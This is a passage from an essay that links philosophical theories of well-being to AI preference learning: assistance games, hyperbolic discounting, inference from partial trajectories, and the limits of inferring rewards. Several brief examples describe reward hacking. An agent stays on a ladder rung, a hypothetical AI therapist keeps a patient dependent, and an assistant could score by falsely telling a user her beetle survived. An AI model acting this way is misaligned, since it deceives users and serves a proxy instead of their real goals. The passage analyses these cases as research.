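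Heathwood argues in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that Parfit's and Overvold's rules also exclude too much. A devoted fan may want her team to win as strongly as she wants most things for herself. Their victory seems good for her, but the rules exclude it because it isn't about her and could have happened without her.

Griffin suggested asking whether what a person wants is one of their central aims. He wanted the stranger on the train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but of the two, the success of his life depended only on his children's prospering. Lukas doubts that this makes enough difference. He imagines that Parfit makes the stranger's cure his great aim, says some encouraging words to him, and then chokes to death while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger remembers the words, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas thinks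 anyone who denied that the recovery benefited Parfit in the original case should deny it here too. But here Parfit tried to do something and succeeded, whereas the exiled parent tried and failed. It is less strange to say that this success made Parfit's life better than to say that the fulfilment of a passing wish did.

Barrett proposes instead that something is good for you only to the extent that you want it for your own sake. A father, for example, may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. You presumably want the stranger to recover for his sake rather than your own, so his recovery doesn't benefit you. A parent usually wants a child to be safe for both their sakes, which explains how the child's safety can be good for the parent too.

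This seems circular if wanting something for a person's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them. Barrett denies that it does. A mother may want her debauched son to become virtuous, for his sake, while admitting that it would lower his welfare. Barrett treats "for whose sake" as a basic feature of a desire, like its strength. That may be right, but people often find it easier to say how strongly they want something than for whose sake they want it. A woman who gives to the hospice where her mother died might have no idea how much of her desire to give is for her own sake.

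### Experience and awareness

A simpler rule is that an outcome can benefit you only if it enters your experience. Parfit called one version of this rule Preference-Hedonism. It counts only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection, which include more than pleasure in the ordinary sense. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and on this theory his life went better for it. The stranger's recovery doesn't benefit you on this theory, because you never experience it.

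But a deception that you never discover doesn't affect your experience either. Lukas cites Thomas Nagel's example of a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In fact they are pretending, and they ridicule him behind his back. Most people would say that his life is worse without the real love he wanted, but if only experience counts, the pretence does him no harm.

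A theory could instead require the person to believe that they have what they want. Lukas reports that Heathwood once suggested a view on which only this belief matters, even if the preference is not satisfied. The businessman has the belief, so this view also fails to explain what is wrong with his life.

It would be better to require that the preference is satisfied and the person knows it. Forrester (2023) defends such a theory in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, where you benefit only if you are aware that you have got what you want, and only while you still want it. Lukas objects that the businessman couldn't tell real love from good acting, so he wouldn't be aware of real love if he had it. This doesn't seem to follow, because a man whose family loves him normally knows it, even though brilliant actors could have fooled him. An awareness requirement can therefore explain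 why the businessman would be better off with a loving family.

Barrett has a more serious worry. Suppose you have hoped for the stranger's recovery ever since you met, and someone tells you that it has happened. Your pleasure at the news is good for you, but the recovery itself still doesn't seem to be a further benefit to you. If it isn't, ignorance was never the main reason Parfit's example was convincing, and an awareness requirement needs some other restriction alongside it.

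In the later paper *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood instead distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only genuine attraction as relevant to well-being. This could help with Alice, who may have gone to the soup kitchen out of duty while being genuinely attracted only to the disco. It helps less with the stranger, because a sympathetic person can be genuinely attracted to the thought of his recovery.

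### Accepting that remote satisfactions count

Lukas thinks we should stop looking for a restriction. On his theory, every satisfied preference benefits the person who has it, in proportion to its strength. He thinks we mistake a negligible benefit for none in Parfit's case because a single mild wish about a stranger is such a small part of what we want. Over a lifetime, each of us has perhaps millions of desires, mostly about ourselves and what is going on around us.

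This keeps what attracts people to preference theories, because it explains, without any special rule, why the businessman is badly off. But Lukas stipulates that the wish is mild and soon forgotten, whereas in Parfit's version you strongly want the stranger to be cured. Some people care more about remote things than about their own comfort. If the woman in Oslo wants her island beetle to survive more than she wants relief from a painful knee, Lukas's theory implies that the beetle's survival would be better for her than the relief, even if she never hears of it. We can't explain away our doubts about that by saying the benefit is too small to notice.

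### Preferences about what happens after death

Many people want certain things to happen after their own deaths, such as their children doing well or their friends visiting their graves. Parfit argued that if an event you never learn of can make your life worse, your death shouldn't change that, because it only guarantees that you will never know. Suppose the exiled parent's children's lives go badly only after he is dead, because of how he raised them. If someone had asked him whether he wanted to have been a successful parent, even if the results came after his death, he would have said yes.

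The argument is persuasive if we already agree that the living exile is worse off. But it doesn't imply that every wish about the future counts. If the stranger on the train recovers after your death, his recovery has no more to do with your life than if he had recovered the week before you died.

Barrett is inclined to say that friends who visit your grave don't benefit you, because you no longer want anything when they come. It is also unclear when the benefit would occur. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) raises this puzzle for any desire that a person no longer has when what they wanted happens. The exile can't be doing badly ten years after his death. Parfit says that the later events make it true that he had a worse life.

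We could avoid the puzzle by requiring, as Forrester does, that the person want the thing when it happens. But Lukas thinks this excludes too many wishes about the past. He might hope that his ancestors made the family money honestly, or that nobody rigged the table tennis tournament he won at school, and he thinks his life would be better if these things were true.

Lukas's own theory has an uncomfortable result in a case from Richard Brandt. A man who has been a sceptic for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but as he is dying he weakens and asks for one. Lukas accepts that if the earlier wish was strong enough, refusing the request would make the man's life as a whole better, but says it would also be cruel and make his last moments worse. Even if Lukas is right about the man's welfare, that doesn't settle how to treat him.

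We don't always need to know whether satisfying a person's preference benefits them. A woman's executor can sell her house and give the money to a bird sanctuary, as her will directs, without deciding whether this does her any good.

### Serving a person and benefiting them

Serving a person means advancing their aims, whatever those are, while benefiting them means making their life go better for them. An executor who carries out a dead woman's wishes serves her, but may or may not benefit her. Serving people usually benefits them too, since people mostly want things for themselves and those close to them.

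The choice that best satisfies a person's preferences can differ from the one that benefits her most. Suppose the woman in Oslo has an AI assistant and can afford either to treat her knee or to save the beetle, but not both. Treating the knee would improve her life by 5 units, but she gives the beetle's survival a weight of 6 on the same scale, so she would choose to save the beetle. Suppose also that she will never learn whether the beetle survived and gets no pleasure from hoping that it did.

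| Outcome | How much she wants it | How much it improves her own life |
|---|---|---|
| Her knee gets better | 5 | 5 |
| The beetle survives | 6 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of her preferences will save the beetle, while one that maximises her welfare will pay for the knee treatment. The zero in the table depends on a theory of welfare that excludes remote preferences. If Lukas is right and the weights measure how strongly she wants each thing, the zero should be a 6, and both assistants will save the beetle.

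The assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed doesn't draw this distinction, because its reward function covers every state of the world, including those that never touch the human's own life. For the woman in Oslo, we can simplify it to

$$R(s) = 5k(s) + 6b(s)$$

where k(s) is 1 if her knee gets better in state s and 0 if it doesn't, and b(s) is 1 if the beetle survives and 0 if it doesn't. Her welfare, on the assumptions in the table, is

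$$W(s) = 5k(s)$$

The game contains R but not W. Once the machine has learned that R assigns 6 to the beetle and 5 to the knee, it has nothing more to learn about her goals, and it saves the beetle. Her knee and the beetle are both just features of the world that affect the reward. Likewise, in the example of staples and paperclips, the machine had to learn how much the human valued each, but not whether the human's life would go better with more staples.

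None of this is a fault in the game if its purpose is to serve people. But treating R as a measure of the woman's welfare would be a mistake, because it would repeat the step Overvold objected to and imply that she could never knowingly give up anything for the beetle.

Designers could restrict the objective so that the assistant gives remote preferences less weight or none. If the assistant multiplies the weight of the preference about the beetle by some number w, it will treat the knee whenever 6w is less than 5, or w is below about 0.83. But the designers need a rule for deciding which preferences are remote, and they will run into the problems described above. A rule that counted only preferences about the user's own life might lead the assistant to ignore the football fan's preference about the team. A rule that treated a preference as satisfied whenever the user believed it was would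 be worse, since the assistant could score 6 by falsely telling the woman that the beetle had survived.

A restricted objective may also defeat the user's purpose. If the woman tells the assistant to donate her money to the conservation scheme and it books her a knee operation instead, she has good reason to be angry. A bank would not divert a customer's donation into her pension on the grounds that the pension would do her more good.

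The other response is to accept that a faithful agent will sometimes serve aims that don't benefit its user. Lawyers and executors do this routinely, and it seems the right default for an assistant spending a competent adult's own money on her instructions. It is less suitable when somebody has provided the money for the user's benefit. An assistant that manages a patient's treatment budget for a public health service shouldn't spend it on beetles, even if the patient wants it to. Developers who accept this response can't cite satisfied preferences as proof that users are better off.

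There should also be limits on how faithfully an assistant serves a person's aims. Overvold's father was informed and determined, and an assistant that simply served his aims would have helped him die and deceive the insurer. A rule against fraud would cover the deception, which wrongs someone else. But to count the loss of his life as a reason against helping him, beyond whatever weight he gives it himself, the assistant would need an estimate of his welfare that his reward function doesn't supply.

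## Inferring preferences from people who are mistaken or impatient

The assistant that had to choose between a knee and a beetle already knew how much its user wanted each. A real system has to estimate this from what people do and say, and the usual methods assume that people choose nearly as well as they can. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and points out that a model might predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what the person values.

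Suppose the smoker lights up on 95 evenings out of 100. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, an observer would infer that an evening with a cigarette is worth ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 more to him than an evening without one. The rule treats the five evenings when he resisted as mistakes, and an assistant that acted on the estimate would keep him supplied with cigarettes.

Evans and colleagues allowed for systematic errors like the smoker's by building a model in which people can have false beliefs and make plans they later abandon. An observer can then look for the combination of wants, beliefs and impatience that best explains what a person did.

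### Hyperbolic discounting

The model represents impatience by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome at a delay of d by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger k means a more impatient person. Take someone with k at 1 and delays in days, and offer them $100 now or $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's money is worth 110/2, or 55, so they take the $100. Now offer them $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. These are worth 100/31, or 3.23, and 110/32, or 3.44, so they choose to wait for the larger sum. But when day 30 comes, they again face a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and they take the $100.

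The choice reverses because a day's delay halves the value of money they could have today, but takes only about 3% off the value of money a month away. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting instead, which multiplies the value by γ^d for some fixed γ. Each extra day then takes off the same proportion, so someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow will make the same choice when both payments are a month later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals, and that people in experiments do show them.

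They give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results has a reward of 30, with one unit of time between each step and the next. Going home has a reward of 0. With k at 1, a person who hasn't yet joined values the whole plan at

$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

so joining and exercising looks better than going home. Once they have joined, the exercise is immediate, and the rest of the plan is worth

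$$-16+\frac{30}{2}=-1$$

so they would rather go home.

An impatient person may plan to exercise at a gym but prefer to go home when the time comes. Whether they buy a membership depends on whether they foresee this change. A naive person expects to keep to the plan, so they buy the membership and then go home without exercising. A sophisticated person realises that they wouldn't exercise, so they don't join. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who sticks to the preferences they had at the start, and so joins and exercises.

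These people all have the same rewards, but an observer who assumed they chose near-rationally would misread two of them. The sophisticated person would seem not to value fitness enough to exercise for it. The naive person's behaviour would make sense to the observer only if that person enjoyed buying memberships or had joined by accident.

### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why two people take different routes to lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees that she would give in too and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

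In the model, each place has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting at first and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 a step later, while the cafe is worth 4 on arrival and 6 a step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 1 in total and the cafe 10. There is also a second donut shop nearer the start. With k at 1, the options look like this before anyone sets off:

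| Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2 | 1.08 |
| Donut shop on the short route | 3 | 0.70 |
| Cafe by the short route | 5 | 1.52 |
| Cafe by the long route | 7 | 1.17 |

Alice heads for the cafe by the short route because it has the highest value. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, a donut is worth 10 − 9/2, or 5.5, and the cafe two steps further on is worth only 2.83, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short route would end in a donut, worth 0.70 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If roadworks blocked the long route, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, because she would end up eating a donut anyway.

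In general, the model says that a person in state s values an action a at

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

The first term is the discounted utility of the action itself. The second is the expected value of what follows, where s' is the next state and a' is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person predicts a' using a delay of d + 1, as though they would still be looking at the donut from a distance when they reached it. A sophisticated person uses a delay of 0, the delay they will actually apply when they get there. Both choose actions by the noisy-choice rule.

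### Working backwards from the route

An observer who sees only the route has to work backwards. Evans and colleagues describe a possible walker by what they believe, how much they like each place, whether they are naive, sophisticated or perfectly consistent, how steeply they discount, and how randomly they choose. Write θ for one such walker and a for the actions observed. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

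so a possible walker becomes more probable if they would have been likely to take this route. The program calculates this for every combination on a grid of values, without favouring any value in advance.

The program infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But her preference can't be strong enough to have made her resist the donut shop.

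If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed. The observer therefore has to estimate her beliefs and preferences together.

Suppose the observer considers only these possibilities:

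| Possible walker | Probability beforehand | Chance of taking this route | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is avoiding the donut shop | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Wants noodles and thinks the shop is open | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Wanders at random | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, scaled so that the column adds up to 1. If the observer then learns that Beth read a notice about the closure that morning, the noodles can no longer explain her route, and the probability that she was avoiding the donut shop rises to 0.67. Knowing what she believed changes what the same route suggests about her preferences.

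The model of Evans and colleagues can infer that a person prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, a walker eats at a donut chain twice and at the cafe once, after taking Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe. A model that assumes the walker is time-consistent infers that the walker prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

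A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on how likely the observer initially thought random choices were. It also depends on what "prefers" means. In the model, the walker prefers whatever has the higher utility before discounting. By that definition, the man who keeps watching television at midnight prefers sleep if its undiscounted utility is higher. But this assumes that his undiscounted preference is the one that should count.

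### Testing the model against human onlookers

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people first saw either Alice or Beth choose the cafe twice, and then rated explanations of the route she took. The highest-rated explanation of Alice's route was that she gave in to temptation, and the highest-rated explanation of Beth's was that she avoided it.

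In the second experiment, people wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. This time they saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the walker had accurate beliefs. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three leading explanations for each route matched theirs.

In the third, 50 people saw the walker who chose donuts twice and the cafe once, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points.

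These experiments tested whether the model explains behaviour as onlookers do. They couldn't test whether it finds a person's real preferences, because Alice and Beth are invented. The onlookers may also have relied on common knowledge about donuts. If a walker had stopped at a vegetarian cafe on the way to a donut shop, fewer people might have mentioned temptation. Evans and colleagues call for more realistic settings and a better standard than human guesses.

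The model can also explain the smoker. Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 to him when he smokes it and −12 the next day, with k at 1. In the evening it is worth 10 − 12/2, or 4, so he smokes. A week in advance, it is worth 10/8 − 12/9, or about −0.08, so he would rather not smoke. However, a contented smoker who gets 4 from each cigarette and suffers no ill effects later would smoke just as often.

To tell the two smokers apart, an observer needs other evidence, such as one of them throwing away his cigarettes every morning or walking home the long way to avoid the kiosk. Even unlimited observation may not be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters can leave their rewards too uncertain to work out what would be best for them. If an assistant did find that a smoker's choices conflict, it could point this out to him. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*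 (2023) suggests that correcting such inconsistencies may be a useful role for an AI adviser with a duty to act in a person's interests.

### Separating goals from beliefs about what comes next

Developers can also ask people to compare examples of what an AI system does. In games and robotics, these are often short clips of behaviour, and people have to judge them without seeing what happens next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask how a system can learn a person's goals from these comparisons if the person is wrong about what would happen next.

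They call a clip a partial trajectory. It consists of states s₀ to s_T and the actions taken between them. They consider three scores that people might use to compare clips:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ | The reward within the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[Q_*(s_t,a_t)-V_*(s_t)\right]$ | How far the actions fall short of the best ones available |
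| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | The reward within the clip, plus what the person expects afterwards |

Here r is the reward function, V\*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally after that. V without the star is the person's own estimate of future reward, which can be wrong. Under the noisy-choice rule, people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total, whichever score is used.

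In their main example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. In clip A, the robot takes one step left. In clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so a person who judged by partial return would prefer A. But someone who knows that moving left leads to a dead end would naturally choose B. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would reasonably choose A.

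Suppose the robot starts on the second of seven squares in a row, and treasure worth 10 lies on the seventh.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage if the person believes in a dead end | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage if the person believes the grid wraps | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return if the person believes in a dead end | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return if the person believes the grid wraps | 8 | 5 |

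For example, a person who believes the grid wraps thinks clip A leaves the robot one step from the treasure. On that belief, the future is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and subtracting 1 for the step already taken gives 8.

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return both predict what each person will choose, but they differ when a system tries to learn the person's goals from the choice. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap, but the person thinks it does and chooses A. A system that uses cumulative advantage and has the real layout assumes the person knows it too. Moving left would then be best only if there were a large reward on the left, so the system infers one.

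A system that uses bootstrapped return can instead conclude that the person expects the left edge to lead to something good, without concluding that they want the robot to be there. It can separate this expectation from a desire for the robot to be there because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end on the same square, V cancels out, and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Comparisons between clips with different endings then provide information about V.

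The same method could help with the man who mistakes petrol for gin. If he likes a clip that ends as he raises the glass, a system using partial return will infer that he values raising that glass. A system using bootstrapped return can attribute his choice to what he expects to taste. But to learn what he thinks of drinking petrol, it would also need his opinion of a clip that shows what happens next.

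### What the alignment theorem proves

Marklund and Van Roy justify bootstrapped return with a theorem based on two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them, so that the person prefers whichever has the higher expected reward in the long run.

The second axiom connects these preferences with preferences between clips. Under this axiom, the person has beliefs about how the robot would act and how the world would respond after any clip. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they expect to follow it. These beliefs can be false, but they must imply that the robot's starting point makes no difference to how often it visits each state in the long run.

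The theorem shows that there is a reward function r and a value function V whose bootstrapped returns match all the person's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, r also represents the person's preferences between whole futures. A system that learned all the person's preferences between clips could therefore recover their goals without knowing whether their beliefs were true.

Real systems have to learn from a limited number of noisy choices. Marklund and Van Roy tested their method under these conditions with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. Only one of them believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method found the shared goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error in the rewards down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is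 a lot for such a small grid. Learning was faster when the two clips in each comparison had the same ending.

The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, as the system assumed. If people instead use partial return, the method still works, because it can set V to zero everywhere. But if they use cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, a system can learn the wrong goals whichever of the three scores it assumes.

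The method also requires that people can see in a clip whether they are getting what they want. Marklund and Van Roy think this gives the method an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's actions but not their reactions to the outcomes. For the traveller who expects a free hotel room, a clip would have to include the night at the airport, because the traveller wouldn't discover the mistake by comparing two itineraries on a screen.

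### When a system mistakes means for ends

Partial return can cause problems even when people's beliefs are true. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

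They prove that the usual method can completely confuse these cases. Suppose a person chooses by bootstrapped return, but the system assumes the person chooses by partial return and learns from comparisons between single steps that start in the same state. With enough data connecting all the states, the learned reward function will equal the person's value function plus a constant. The system will therefore treat whatever the person expects to lead to good things as good in itself.

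A small error of this kind can do great harm. In another of their examples, an agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a large reward M. It then returns to the ordinary state, which it has only a small chance ε of leaving at each step. The agent can also choose to stay in the unpleasant state.

If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, an agent that keeps going round earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the system mistakenly gives the unpleasant state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while going round appears to earn about 1.03. The agent will then stay there forever and actually earn −1 per step, the worst possible result.

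Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar result from earlier experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it learned to value each short period without compulsive handwashing, it might keep arranging such periods and never help the patient recover, since a recovered patient would no longer need it.

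The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about small errors covers only the example with three states. Still, the example shows why partly separating means from ends may not be enough. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a system will be able to separate them perfectly.

### Inferring beliefs with language models

In the donut-shop model, researchers had to specify every place, belief and possible action by hand. Language models can now do some of this work. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) returns to the problem of choosing a restaurant that may be closed. A language model proposes what the diner might prefer and judges which actions each preference would make likely. A separate calculation then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

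*AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a person is likely to believe something, given what they saw and what they believed before. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together, starting from all the places where an object might be and using a language model to estimate how likely each action is. These methods make it easier to describe new situations, but the restaurant task still includes only a few possible preferences, and its diner, like Alice, is fictional.

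*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers what happens when the people whose judgements train an AI agent misjudge its abilities. Someone might prefer a cautious plan only because they think the agent would bungle a bolder one. The paper shows, in theory and in simulations, that such mistakes can make the trained agent behave worse. It also reports that giving people information beforehand changed both their beliefs and their preferences. It does not test whether more accurate beliefs improve a system trained from start to finish on human judgements.

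*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a mathematical account of what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour and illustrates it with conceptual examples.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, come closer to everyday use. They had people with software expertise examine 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the programmer's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both, and following it literally would not have been enough to finish the job. The agent recognised the problem and acted on it in only 9 of these. In 22 it followed the instruction, and in 16 it asked for clarification without questioning the programmer's mistaken view of the problem.

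In an example from the paper, a user sees an error message about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment and can't find it. The user's preference for reinstalling is ill-informed, and the agent can discover this by checking the computer.

Only some of the 47 instructions were ill-informed in this way. Twenty-three contained an error, while in the other 24 the programmer had only left something out. The reviewers attributed 25 of the 47 to the programmer's limited view of the project and 17 to personal preferences, experience or assumptions.

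Ruan and colleagues also built a test of 390 invented cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences. For each user, a language model wrote a mistaken belief, a request based on that belief and a ten-turn conversation. The AI systems under test had to infer the belief, describe the user and propose a solution. Another language model marked their answers against a checklist. On a sample of 300 answers, this second model's marks agreed with human marks 83% to 87% of the time.

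When GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the request and its immediate context, its solutions scored 24% on average across the four subjects. Asking it to first infer the user's belief and background raised the average to 37%, while asking it to think step by step raised it only to 26%. With the ten-turn conversation as well, the average reached 68%, so the evidence in the conversation helped more than the instruction to think about the user's beliefs. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 5's score on the personal-preference cases fell from 32% to 27%.

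Even with the full conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol was better at identifying users' beliefs than at describing their background and preferences. It scored 63% to 75% on beliefs, depending on the subject, and 36% to 51% on background and preferences. Ruan and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to do all three tasks. With ten turns of conversation, the training raised its solution scores by 8 to 11 percentage points.

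These results suggest that AI systems can make practical use of inferences about what a user believes. But each invented case had a known belief and a correct solution for grading the answer, and in the real conversations the agent could check the user's assumptions against the code. An agent would have no such way to check whether a woman was right about the sweetheart she wanted to marry.

Impatience has received less attention in this work. A man who wants to watch another episode at midnight may have no false belief for an assistant to correct. To understand him, the assistant would have to estimate both what he wants and how he discounts the future, as Evans and colleagues proposed.

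*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with discounting and how far ahead the chooser plans, but it studies language models, not people. The researchers estimated each model's preferences from its answers to questions, then used them to predict its choices in the final round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. In every game, the models took more for themselves than predicted.

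## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

A system can find the preference behind a mistake if its designers decide in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. The donut-shop model, for instance, allowed for false beliefs, impatience and random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who assumes nothing about a person's mistakes can't work out what the person wants, even after learning what the person would do in every possible situation.

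They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever procedure turns R into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. Together, the two produce a policy π, a complete description of what the person does in each situation:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

### One order with three explanations

Suppose a woman orders tea whenever she can have tea or coffee. Here are three explanations:

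| Explanation | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her | How she chooses | What an assistant should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the drink she likes more | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the drink she likes less | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Orders tea out of habit | Whichever is cheaper |

All three predict that she will order tea every time, so watching her order again won't distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

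Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves a person's ranking of options unchanged. Other ambiguity would disappear if the observer could watch a perfectly rational person in enough different settings. But when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, more settings don't help, because the policy π already covers all of them.

The assistant also has no strategy that avoids a loss in both cases. If it brings tea to the anti-rational woman or coffee to the rational one, she loses 1 compared with the better drink. If it tosses a coin, she loses 0.5 on average in either case, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. Whatever an agent does, under some reward function it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy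 could have.

A person's behaviour can fit opposite reward functions without an explanation as strange as the woman ordering tea because she hates it. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet, which ends the hand. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and she acts rationally on either.

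We could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work for human observers, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They give four reasons why this doesn't pick out the intended explanation:

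1. A program that describes a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the policy itself.
2. Some useless explanations are almost that short. One says that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so that nobody ever makes a mistake.
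3. A sensible explanation has to include more than the policy, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.
4. Any explanation has an opposite that reverses the sign of every reward and makes the planner seek the lowest total. This takes only a few more characters of code.

The third point is a conjecture, but there is evidence for it. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to give the size of the effect for each product. But even if the conjecture is false, the fourth point means that an assistant can't use simplicity to determine whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

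The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stood for the correct explanation, but they would need to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, since other useless explanations can divide the policy between the two.

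People often judge that a friend wants one thing but keeps doing another, and other friends often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system would need such assumptions too. Assuming that people don't consistently choose what they like least would rule out the anti-rational tea drinker. But we still couldn't tell whether a man who smokes every evening loves cigarettes or keeps making the same mistake.

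### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A system that attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

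They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This still allows for someone who always acts against their own wishes, so they needed another assumption. In one version, they gave the system information about what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In another, they assumed that the person was close to rational, so they started with a network trained to copy a perfect planner.

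They tested these methods on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version that chose with random noise. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it planned using the inferred rewards.

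| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume the noisy-choice rule | 79.7% |
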